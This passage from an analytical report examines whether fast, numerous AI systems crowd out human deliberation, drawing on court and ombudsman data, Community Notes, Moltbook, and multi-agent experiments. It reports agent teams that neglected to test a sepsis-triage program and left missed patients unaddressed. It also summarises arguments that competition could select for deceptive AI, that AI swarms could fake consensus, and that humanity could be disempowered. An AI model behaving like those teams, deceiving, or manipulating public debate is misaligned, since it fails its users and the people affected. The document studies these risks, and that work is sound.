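The courts' workload depends on the total number of filings as well as the self-represented share. Self-represented filings rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, but filings by lawyers fell slightly, so the overall number rose by only 3%. The mix of cases before judges therefore changed more than the number. Self-represented cases may take longer to handle, and Schmitz and colleagues cite work by Shah and Levy that found these cases had also become longer. The filing data do not record how many hours judges spend on each case. An early dismissal may be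 a sound decision about a hopeless claim or a hurried decision about a good claim that was poorly presented. Data on hours per case, or on how often higher courts reverse these dismissals, would help to show which is happening.

### AI to read what AI wrote

Software is the obvious alternative for an office that cannot hire enough people to read its mail. Governments introduced AI tools explicitly in response to flooding in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. UK authorities, for instance, used AI to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans, and Brazilian authorities used it to better detect AI-generated medical certificates in disability benefit claims. Wiltshire Council in England is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to 凤凰网.

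These are documented but mild cases of delegation under pressure, because nearly all the tools in the dataset handle a single step and people still decide. Respondents to the Housing Ombudsman's consultation expected more investment in AI, but said that it should not make the decisions.

Even a single step can determine what the decision-maker sees. A sentiment tool would report that Sydney's submissions were overwhelmingly in favour, which the council could have learned by reading the first fifty. It might not pick out the one that mentioned a blocked drain. In a planning decision, people's reasons usually matter more than how many are for or against, and a count of opinions covers only those who chose to respond.

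Checking such a tool is hard because a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose that a school board uses a program to summarise 4,000 letters, and that staff read a random 200 in full and find no important omissions. This suggests that the program is generally good, but at the usual 95% confidence level, it could still have missed important points in nearly 60 of the 4,000 letters, including one from a parent who knows about a dangerous crossing.

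The first link could also apply if both sides used AI. If claimants' agents learned which phrases made an agency's software mark a case as urgent, they would all start using them. The agency would change its filter, and the agents would adapt again. The cases that Schmitz and colleagues describe have not gone nearly this far, mainly because people still make the submissions.

### Erosion, adaptation or access

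The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI erodes civic institutions even when it works as intended. They say it undermines expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. On this account, accurate summaries would not remove the danger, because a caseworker who reads only summaries may gradually lose the ability to notice what they leave out.

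Scully and Henderson report that AI saves time for the staff of members of the US House of Representatives, but that lawyers in the office that drafts the House's bills now spend longer cleaning up the staff's AI-written text than they would need to draft it themselves. The evidence does not yet establish the general claim that competition among fast AI systems crowds out human deliberation. The Housing Ombudsman's steady quality scores are somewhat reassuring, but they cover a period before most of its planned investment in AI. Comparing caseworkers who read whole files with those who read summaries would be a fairer test.

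Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take the effects of AI seriously and call for institutional reform. But they expect the pace of those effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. The evidence on public services partly supports this. Models that could write a rent appeal have existed for years, yet 99.9% of tenants still do not appeal. The number of self-represented plaintiffs has grown over several years, which gives courts some time to respond.

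Even when change is slow, an office is at risk if its users adapt faster than it does. A tenant needs only a free chatbot, while an agency may need a budget, new software and sometimes a new law. Schmitz and colleagues note that major redesigns can take years, so they expect governments to turn first to fees, caps and identity checks. Yet the Housing Ombudsman increased its output more than two and a half times in two years, mostly through ordinary means such as recruitment. The relative speed of users and agencies therefore has to be measured separately for each service.

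Others see much of the surge as good news, because people are claiming rights that they always had. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) observes that modern states have often deliberately made procedures difficult to ration demand. An office that carefully considered 2,000 letters while 20,000 people with valid claims gave up on the form heard only some of the people affected. By that standard its deliberation was already poor, and the backlog only reveals a need that used to be hidden.

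The ombudsman's results support this view. It found fault with the landlord in 85% of the cases it investigated in 2024-25, the same rate as the year before, although new cases rose by 39%. If many of the new complaints had been baseless, that rate should have fallen, unless staff screened them out first or had not yet reached them.

The court results are less encouraging, since the flagged complaints failed more often. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice, which means a real chance of a remedy. But access to drafting still has some value, because people may want a court to hear them whether or not they win. If self-represented plaintiffs file 55% more cases and win at the same rate as before, the number who win also rises by 55%.

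A tenant who would never have complained without a chatbot gains even if the decision takes 14 months. But a tenant who would have complained anyway is worse off, because the decision would once have taken five months.

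## Evidence from public debate

The third link of the hypothesis, loss of influence, is harder to test in public debate than in complaints to an ombudsman. A complaint ends in a decision, so an analyst can count how many people got one and how long they waited. In public debate, people discuss an issue until they lose interest, and the effects of their conclusions on votes and laws are hard to trace. The closest measurable signs are how long a topic holds people's attention, whether people still get answers from one another, and whether corrections appear while people are still reading about the topic.

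### Topics come and go faster

Topics were losing the public's attention sooner well before chatbots existed. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, used about 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most popular hashtags hour by hour. In 2013 a hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average. By 2016 the average had fallen by about a third, to 11.9 hours.

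Hashtags rose and fell more steeply over those years, but their peaks were no higher. The researchers found similar trends in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. Visits to Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers hardly sped up, perhaps because popularity matters less there.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which topics compete for a limited supply of attention. A topic grows as people imitate one another, then bores them, and a newer topic takes its place. For a single topic on its own, the volume of posts at time t before or after the peak is

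L(t) = (2K·r_p/r_c) · e^(−r_p·t)/(1 + e^(−r_p·t))²

Here r_p is the rate at which people produce posts, r_c is the rate at which they consume them, and K sets the overall limit. The peak height is then K·r_p/(2r_c), and the topic stays above half its peak for about 3.5/r_p. If people both write and read twice as fast, the peak stays the same and the topic lasts half as long, which matches the data.

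The formula also suggests that an AI-driven surge would differ from the older trend in the height of its peaks. If AI agents doubled the rate of posting while people read no faster, topics would again last half as long, but their peaks would be twice as high. This is only a rough guide, because the single-topic version of the formula leaves out competition between topics.

AI therefore did not start this acceleration, and a chart showing that topics hold attention for less and less time is not evidence that AI is crowding people out. Short bursts of attention also don't always harm deliberation. People can settle within ten minutes whether a bridge is closed, but twelve hours is too short to work out whether the city should replace it, unless the topic comes back or the discussion continues somewhere that depends less on novelty.

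### Bots that talk to one another

In 2023 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit described an online forum whose designers had added AI bots to improve the discussions. The bots talked to each other and sidelined the human participants. The story fits the hypothesis well, since each bot apparently worked as intended. But Hammond and colleagues, who retell it in a footnote, call it harmless and cite only a personal communication, so there are no figures to check.

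A controlled experiment points the other way. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran nine online discussions with 221 students over four days. Without AI participants, 63% of the students got no reply. With them, 27% got no reply, or 21% if the AI agents had individual personas. Some of this drop may come simply from the agents' own replies. However, the students' contributions also became more varied. Their average similarity in meaning fell from 0.40 to about 0.30, where 1 means identical.

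The number of AI agents in a discussion probably matters. A few helpful agents can prompt people to say more, but in the same research, agents talking only to one another covered a narrow range of ideas. In simulated Reddit discussions, the similarity between comments was 0.54 for ordinary AI agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, compared with 0.23 for real Reddit users.

The largest test of a discussion dominated by AI is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to mid-June. Some agents posted far faster than a person could. *Autoreflection* describes one that averaged a comment every two and a half minutes for eleven days, with almost half of its comments less than five seconds apart.

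People influenced much of this activity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how much from the timing of posts. Many agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so regular posting suggested that an agent was running by itself, while irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts in the first two weeks to classify, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared to be under human influence, and 29.9% were unclear.

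These are shares of agents, and the autonomous ones posted about twice as often, so their share of posts was probably higher. However, regular timing shows only that nobody was prompting an agent from moment to moment. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) adds that Moltbook does not verify whether an agent is autonomous. Li also cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

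Moltbook provides only weak evidence for the first link, that agents react to one another. Four accounts with closely coordinated timing wrote about 32% of all comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. Almost 94% of comments answered a post directly instead of continuing a conversation. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) also found that agents rarely argued.

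*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found some emotional contagion, with hostile early posts leading to more conflict in later replies. But agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually disengaged, so the kind of feedback loop that drove the flash crash did not develop.

Lai and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook repeated themselves more over the weeks and grew slightly more alike. In interviews and a survey, owners of the most original agents said that they valued novelty and kept supplying fresh material. The interviews covered only 11 people and the survey 53, so this result is tentative but worth following up. It suggests that discussion among AI agents still depends on what people contribute.

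Someone could also flood a human forum on purpose. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once.

AI accounts could create a false consensus, which is dangerous because people judge an idea partly by how many others seem to support it. A crowd's judgement is most reliable when its members judge independently. If 1,000 residents discuss a new bypass and one campaign adds 4,000 AI accounts, a reader sees 5,000 opinions from only 1,001 independent sources. Schroeder and colleagues expect that readers and ranking algorithms might then rely on fame and follower counts instead, making ordinary people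 less likely to be heard.

They present these harms as conditional and note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on trusted news outlets. A single swarm is also an example of misuse rather than of competition crowding out deliberation. Competition would be the cause if rival campaigns each felt obliged to build a swarm because the others had one.

### Facts that pass through many models

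AI models now write many articles from other articles, so a mistake can spread without any person repeating it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with models that are now obsolete. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

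No exact repeat with current models seems to exist. In the closest study, *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news story about library renovations through 100 successive copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy had to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 facts survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt.

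The instruction encouraged each copy to shorten the text, so this experiment measures omission more than error. The omissions could still mislead people. Across the researchers' experiments, readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

Stronger models also damage text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Newer models have since replaced all three. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing made claims in medical texts sound more and more certain.

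In all these tests the text moves in one direction, but *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) examined a feedback loop in which AI writers received earlier AI articles as part of their source material. A comparison group received fresh outside material instead. Both groups also kept receiving a mixture of true and false accounts, most of them false.

By the last round, the loop had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.3 points. Articles could attribute the claim to someone, which kept it available to the next writer. A reader who checked only whether articles asserted falsehoods would have thought the loop was helping.

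### Corrections after the audience has left

The best data on the speed of corrections come from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers propose short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. The public sees a note only if raters who normally disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. This modest form of deliberation takes time.

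According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites an average of 26 hours and reports that only about 9% of notes ever appear.

The delay makes a note much less effective. Suppose a note halves a post's remaining views. A note that appears after 80% of the audience has seen the post would prevent only 10% of the total views, while one that appears after 40% have seen it would prevent 30%.

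Real notes show the same pattern. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that a note attached within 12 hours prevented 673 reposts on average, compared with 95 for a note attached after 23 to 47 hours. Later notes had no detectable effect. Part of this difference may arise because popular posts get notes sooner.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of the posts that later received notes had a fact-checking reply within two hours. Most of the delay before a note appears therefore comes from writing it and getting enough people to agree on it.

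AI has begun to speed up the writing of Community Notes on X. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, and the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% over the following year. The largest AI writer belongs to the company that runs X. It wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work at the company. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no note by a human writer.

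People still have to rate the notes, and this has become the bottleneck. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reported a median of 10.4 hours to the first note on a misleading health post and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found 6.1 to 7.1 hours to the first note and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours to a verdict. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that writing got faster while rating hardly sped up.

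The scoring formula shows why ratings are so important. Laprevotte calculates that X's main formula treats each note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero. If a note has k ratings with an average of r̄, after adjustment for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, its score is

r̄ · k/(k + 8.97)

and it needs at least 0.40 to appear. A note with an average of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings. At five ratings an hour, that takes just over seven hours. If AI doubled the number of notes and the volunteers did no more rating, the same note would wait more than 14 hours.

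Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes that were rated well enough to be published but had too few ratings. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. This is a clear case of overload, in which good corrections stay unpublished because volunteers never get round to approving them.

The AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe reduces the burden on volunteers by predicting which notes people will like and deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. Its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of published notes, so it produced almost four times as many published notes per rating as everyone else. Volunteers still make the final decision, but software increasingly selects the corrections they consider, so a true but unpopular correction might never reach them.

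It is less clear whether readers now see corrections sooner. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI notes that earned a helpful rating took a median of 7.4 hours to do so, compared with 5.9 for human notes. A lower threshold for publication would help only slightly. Laprevotte replayed past ratings under a rule that publishes a note once its support is stronger than that of several earlier published notes. Notes that qualified under both this rule and the existing one appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under the new rule.

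A lower bar could also make manipulation easier. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress a helpful note. Meta has tried a similar system and found it too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

Many X users skip the Community Notes process and ask Grok, X's chatbot, to check posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok answered in a median of 59 seconds, and that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts people asked about had no Community Note of any kind. Grok can also confirm that a post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts from the same set, but X's system does not display such notes.

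Grok's answer reaches people before the verdict of human volunteers, which never comes for most posts. If Grok is usually right, the volunteers lose influence but readers are better off, so the third link holds and the fourth fails. If Grok is often wrong, its speed does harm. Response times do not show how often it is right.

### How much people see and believe

Automated accounts can post a lot without reaching many people. Li cites an analysis that found that over 93% of comments on Moltbook received no reply. Schroeder and colleagues give an example from before generative AI, the Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

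Schroeder and colleagues note that the campaign may also have aimed to spread distrust, so they do not call it a complete failure. They argue that its human operators faced limits on cost and speed that AI could remove. That is plausible, but cheaper posts still compete for the same limited attention, so a campaign with a hundred times as many posts may mostly reach the same few people more often.

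When people pay attention, AI can change their minds, and this can make their beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 Turbo used evidence to argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI's speed may have helped, since it could immediately answer each person's particular reasons.

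The participants had agreed to talk with an AI that researchers had instructed to correct them. Someone could instruct the same model to mislead people. The experiment therefore counts against the broad claim that fast automated replies degrade discourse, but we can infer little from it about a forum where many agents pursue competing goals.

### What to measure

An analyst who suspects that automated replies are crowding people out of a debate could track these signs. The figures are starting points, and people may still be crowded out of a debate that stays within them.

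| Measure | Available figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a post's audience reached before a correction | About 80% on X | Stays high although AI writes notes faster |
| Share of proposed corrections that reach the public | About 9% on X | Falls as the number of proposals grows |
| Share of people who get no reply from another person | None that excludes AI replies | Rises after AI agents join |
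| Accounts per independent operator | About 88 agents per human account on Moltbook | Rises on a forum meant for people |
| Time a topic stays popular | 11.9 hours for top hashtags in 2016 | Falls while peaks in posting grow higher |

The share of the audience that sees a post before its correction is a more useful measure than the delay in hours. A ten-hour delay matters little for a post that people read for a month, but it makes a correction almost useless for a post that gets most of its readers within a few hours.

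These measures cover attention and influence. An analyst could test whether people end up worse informed by asking a sample of them factual questions about a topic when it first appears and again a week later. Comparing topics that attracted many automated replies with similar topics that attracted few would help separate the effect of AI from the acceleration that predates it.

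## Telling this risk from the misalignment of one system

When people end up worse off after fast AI systems arrive, the cause may be one system that pursues the wrong aim, or competition among many systems that each do what their users want. The two can look alike from outside, but they need different fixes. Retraining a misaligned system doesn't end a race among systems that work as intended, and an industry-wide speed limit doesn't correct a misaligned system's aim.

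### Two faithful systems

In a hypothetical example, a storm grounds hundreds of flights, and two travel agencies each have an AI system that can rebook their stranded customers. Each agency can let its system act at once or have staff first review the plan and find out who most needs to travel, such as a passenger due for surgery. Seats are scarce, and whichever agency books first gets the best ones. The table gives agency A's payoff first and agency B's second.

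| | B reviews | B reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A reacts at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B reviews, A gets 4 by reacting and 3 by reviewing. If B reacts, A gets 2 by reacting and 1 by reviewing. Reacting therefore gets A one more point, whatever A believes about B. The same holds for B, so both react and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by reviewing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

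Suppose that each AI system faithfully pursues its own agency's goals and no others. It will still recommend reacting, because that is better for its agency whatever the other agency does. Neither system is misaligned and nobody has made a mistake, yet both agencies do worse than they could have, and the passenger due for surgery may lose the seat. A system that served both agencies would recommend review.

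The result depends on the payoffs. If hasty bookings caused so many expensive mistakes that reacting alone brought 2.5 instead of 4, reviewing would be the better choice for any agency more than two-thirds sure that the other would review too. The agencies would then only need reassurance about each other's choice. And if both agencies got 3.5 when both reacted, they would have no reason to regret the race. In the evolutionary models, speed gives the same private advantage across a whole population.

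### Four tests

An analyst can try to tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. It helps to include a third possible cause, which is that the systems harm people by interacting, whatever their speed. The AI assistants that reserved every table in town would still leave other diners without one if they took a week to do it.

| Change | One misaligned system | Harmful interaction at any speed | A race to react first |
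|---|---|---|---|
| Make every system faithful to its user | Harm stops | Harm continues | Harm continues |
| Run one system alone at the same speed | Harm continues if it is the faulty one | Harm stops | Harm stops |
| Slow all systems equally | Each action is as harmful as before, but people may catch more of them | Harm continues | Harm shrinks if people have time to deliberate |
| Slow only one system | Harm falls if it is the faulty one | Little changes | The slowed system's user loses out and rivals gain |

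Slowing all the systems helps only if it gives people enough time to act. A full second, instead of a thousandth of a second, is still too short for a committee. If only one system is slowed, its user loses business but does not always fail. In the earlier pricing example, the slow firm survived while its faster rival took most of the gain.

If harm falls when every system is slowed, that fits both explanations, because extra time also helps people catch a misaligned system. One way to separate them is to slow the systems both when they share a market and when each runs alone. In an invented example, slowing cuts harmful bookings from 20 to 8 per thousand in the shared market and from 6 to 3 when each system runs alone. Catching individual faults then explains about 3 of the 12 bookings avoided in the shared market, and the other 9 depend on the systems being together. This assumes that people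 catch individual faults equally well in both settings.

Records of what the reviewers changed would also help tell the two risks apart. Misalignment is the more likely cause if the reviewers mostly stopped bookings that the system's user would have rejected, and competition is more likely if they mostly changed bookings that suited the user but shut out people with greater need.

The 2010 flash crash accidentally provided a version of this test. Futures prices began to recover after a five-second pause in trading. Nobody could have found a faulty program in that time, so the recovery suggests that the problem was a loop between the programs. Five seconds is also too short for people to deliberate, so the recovery shows only that breaking the loop helped.

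The hardest test to run is the one that requires every system to be faithful to its user, because nobody can yet guarantee that. A rough substitute is to show users a sample of their systems' actions and ask whether they would have approved each one. Running a system alone in a simulation is much easier, but the results can be misleading.

### A team that overlooked patients

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found models that behaved well alone but much worse in a team. They asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100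 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

One agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent split it among eight coders, all running on the same model and unable to message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. A 59-point gap means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. For the other two models, the gap was about 5 points or less.

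The pattern changed with the task. When the models built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety in one kind of team is therefore weak evidence of its safety in another.

The researchers used another model to search the transcripts for an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of that difference. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders in a crowd each assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. The evidence for it was weaker in the recommender task.

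Speed probably had little to do with the harm. The researchers did not vary it or reward agents for finishing first. They brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level without slowing the agents down, by making one coder responsible for overall safety and having the manager write a safety specification. Interaction caused the harm only in a broad sense, since the coders shared one goal and were not reacting to rivals. Each looked after one piece of the work.

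The experiment also shows why running one system alone isn't a complete test, because a system may be unfaithful to its user even if harm appears only in a group. The user had asked for safety as well as savings, so agents that noticed missed patients and left them to somebody else served the user badly.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

The agents in the second experiment were closer to the two travel agencies, because each served a different user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models in each. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use, programmers shared the computers that check code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of users shared a food order or a booking.

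The table shows results for the two Claude models when team members could message one another. The figures for the budget and the code checks are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, team v. coordinator | Sonnet 5, team v. coordinator |
|---|---|---|
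| AI budget | 30% v. 64% | 12% v. 32% |
| Code checks | 81% v. 92% | 78% v. 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% v. 84.3% | 65.3% v. 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

This is good evidence that separate agents can produce worse results than one agent with the same abilities, but it is not evidence of a race. With the shared budget, many agents did too little. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, whereas a race to react first should make agents act sooner and more often. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions about urgent bookings and following up on information raised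 the team's result from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

Timing did matter for the group orders and bookings. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, somebody sent the special request to the agent that finalised the order, but the message reached that agent before it checked out only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents that received the request in time honoured it in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not.

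Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs. Repeated without changes, they succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, success rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Checking out too early is a small-scale form of pre-emption, but the experiment doesn't isolate speed, because the block made the agent read as well as wait and nobody gained by checking out first. Isolating speed would require adding a pause without the messages, or a reward for finishing early.

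Agents can also do harm together without responding to one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to spread their requests across services. Some groups gave every member the same random number, and others gave each member a different one. In two of the models, both kinds of group chose each service at nearly the same overall rate, but the groups with different numbers completed more requests. Agents with the same number tend to crowd onto the same service, just as nine people choosing between two queues would all join the same one if they followed a single coin toss. If each person tossed their own coin, they would spread out. Each agent would look fine if examined alone, and slowing them all down would not help.

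### Other accounts of structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI could cause harm without a faulty system or a malicious user. They wrote that analysts had concentrated on misuse and accidents, and that some dangers, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. They suggested also asking how AI changes the situation people are in. For example, it might create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or make a competition look more like winner-take-all, and instant rebooking does both to the travel agencies.

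*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that reserving the category of structural risk for risks in which structural causes are "especially important" leaves its boundaries vague. Most real failures have several causes, so it is more useful to estimate how much each contributes than to assign the whole failure to one category.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch took the structural idea to its extreme in his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It describes stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. A robust agent-agnostic process leads to much the same result whoever carries out its steps. If agency A closed in the storm example, another agency with the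 same payoffs would make the same choice. Slowing only one firm therefore achieves little when many others can take its place. The crowding-out hypothesis concerns a narrower mechanism, and its harms can be as small as a badly allocated seat.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks describes how competition could change the AI systems themselves. If systems vary, some traits make them more successful, and developers copy the successful systems, those traits will spread. He argues that selfishness and deception could be among them, even if nobody sets out to build a selfish system. Competition among faithful systems might therefore eventually produce unfaithful ones.

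*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the work closest to the crowding-out hypothesis. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour, thought and participation. As AI replaces these, people lose the leverage that strikes, spending and votes now give them. This can happen even if AI is slow. An AI worker that took a week over each task would still weaken a union if it were cheap enough. Slowing every system might therefore restore deliberation without restoring people's bargaining power. Conversely, fast AI can crowd out a council's deliberation even while the law still requires the council's approval.

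Hammond and colleagues offer the most detailed classification. They distinguish three ways for groups of agents to fail:

- miscoordination, when agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as in the sepsis teams
- conflict, when agents with different goals make one another worse off, as in the storm example
- collusion, when agents cooperate in ways that harm others, as when pricing programs keep prices high

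"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security. The crowding out of human deliberation stems mainly from selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and problems of trust. The classification has no separate failure mode for lost human deliberation, so an analyst relying on it alone could record a conflict between agents but overlook that the agents had bypassed a human committee.

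### How experts rate the danger

Experts consider multi-agent risks serious, but not among the most severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 AI risks, and the experts estimated how much harm the ones they knew about would do over five years. 109 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures.

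Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, whose average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated, on average, a 5% to 10% chance that multi-agent risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Under the same assumption, they put the chance at 9% for misaligned AI and 7% for competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release unsafe systems to stay ahead. Without new precautions, competitive dynamics ranked among the top five risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe.

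None of these figures is an estimate for crowding out, which overlaps with several of the survey's categories, including multi-agent risks, competitive dynamics, the loss of human agency, and the failure of regulation to keep pace. The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

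### Would aligned systems agree to slow down?

The main objection to the storm example is that capable, faithful systems would help their users avoid the worse outcome. Each would warn its agency that both agencies were likely to get 2 points when they could get 3, and would offer to negotiate a review period that both would observe. A similar objection applies to Critch's stories, since an automated company that truly served its shareholders would not use up the resources they need to live.

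Game theory gives this objection some support. Suppose that another storm follows each one with probability δ (delta), and that each agency can see what the other did. They agree to review, and to stop reviewing permanently if either breaks the agreement. An agency that breaks it gains one point now and loses one point in every later storm. An agency does at least as well by keeping the agreement if δ is at least 0.5, so two firms that expect to meet again often could slow down without an outside authority.

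But their users may still be unable to trust each other. An agency could have its staff approve each plan in ten seconds and call this a review, and its rival might not find out for months. If cheating stays hidden for n storms, the agreement holds only if

δⁿ ≥ 0.5.

With δ = 0.9, the agreement survives if cheating is detected within six storms, but not if detection takes seven. Trust is also harder to sustain among more agencies. If each of 20 agencies has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. A faithful system that took this into account might well advise its own agency to react at once. The Delphi study describes the same problem among AI developers, where a company that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while the benefits go to society at large.

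Messaging alone does not ensure cooperation, at least among current agents. In the clinic scenarios run both with and without messaging, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with it and 81.0% without it, although all the teams could leave notes in patients' records. Teams of four or eight that shared the AI budget did better than the coordinator once they had a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. Rival companies usually have no such leader. These agents also had no instructions to negotiate a common pace, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they could.

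Agreeing to slow down might not help everybody, either. Two agencies that agree to respond slowly could be protecting their profits at passengers' expense, and a competition authority might treat the agreement as a cartel. If their AI systems reached the agreement in milliseconds, they would have done so without consulting passengers.

The objection is therefore strongest where a few firms deal with one another repeatedly and can inspect each other's procedures, and much weaker among thousands of anonymous traders or apartment hunters. It can also be tested, because if capable, aligned systems solve the problem, review times should stop shrinking or even grow as the systems improve, without a new rule forcing the change.

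### When both risks are present

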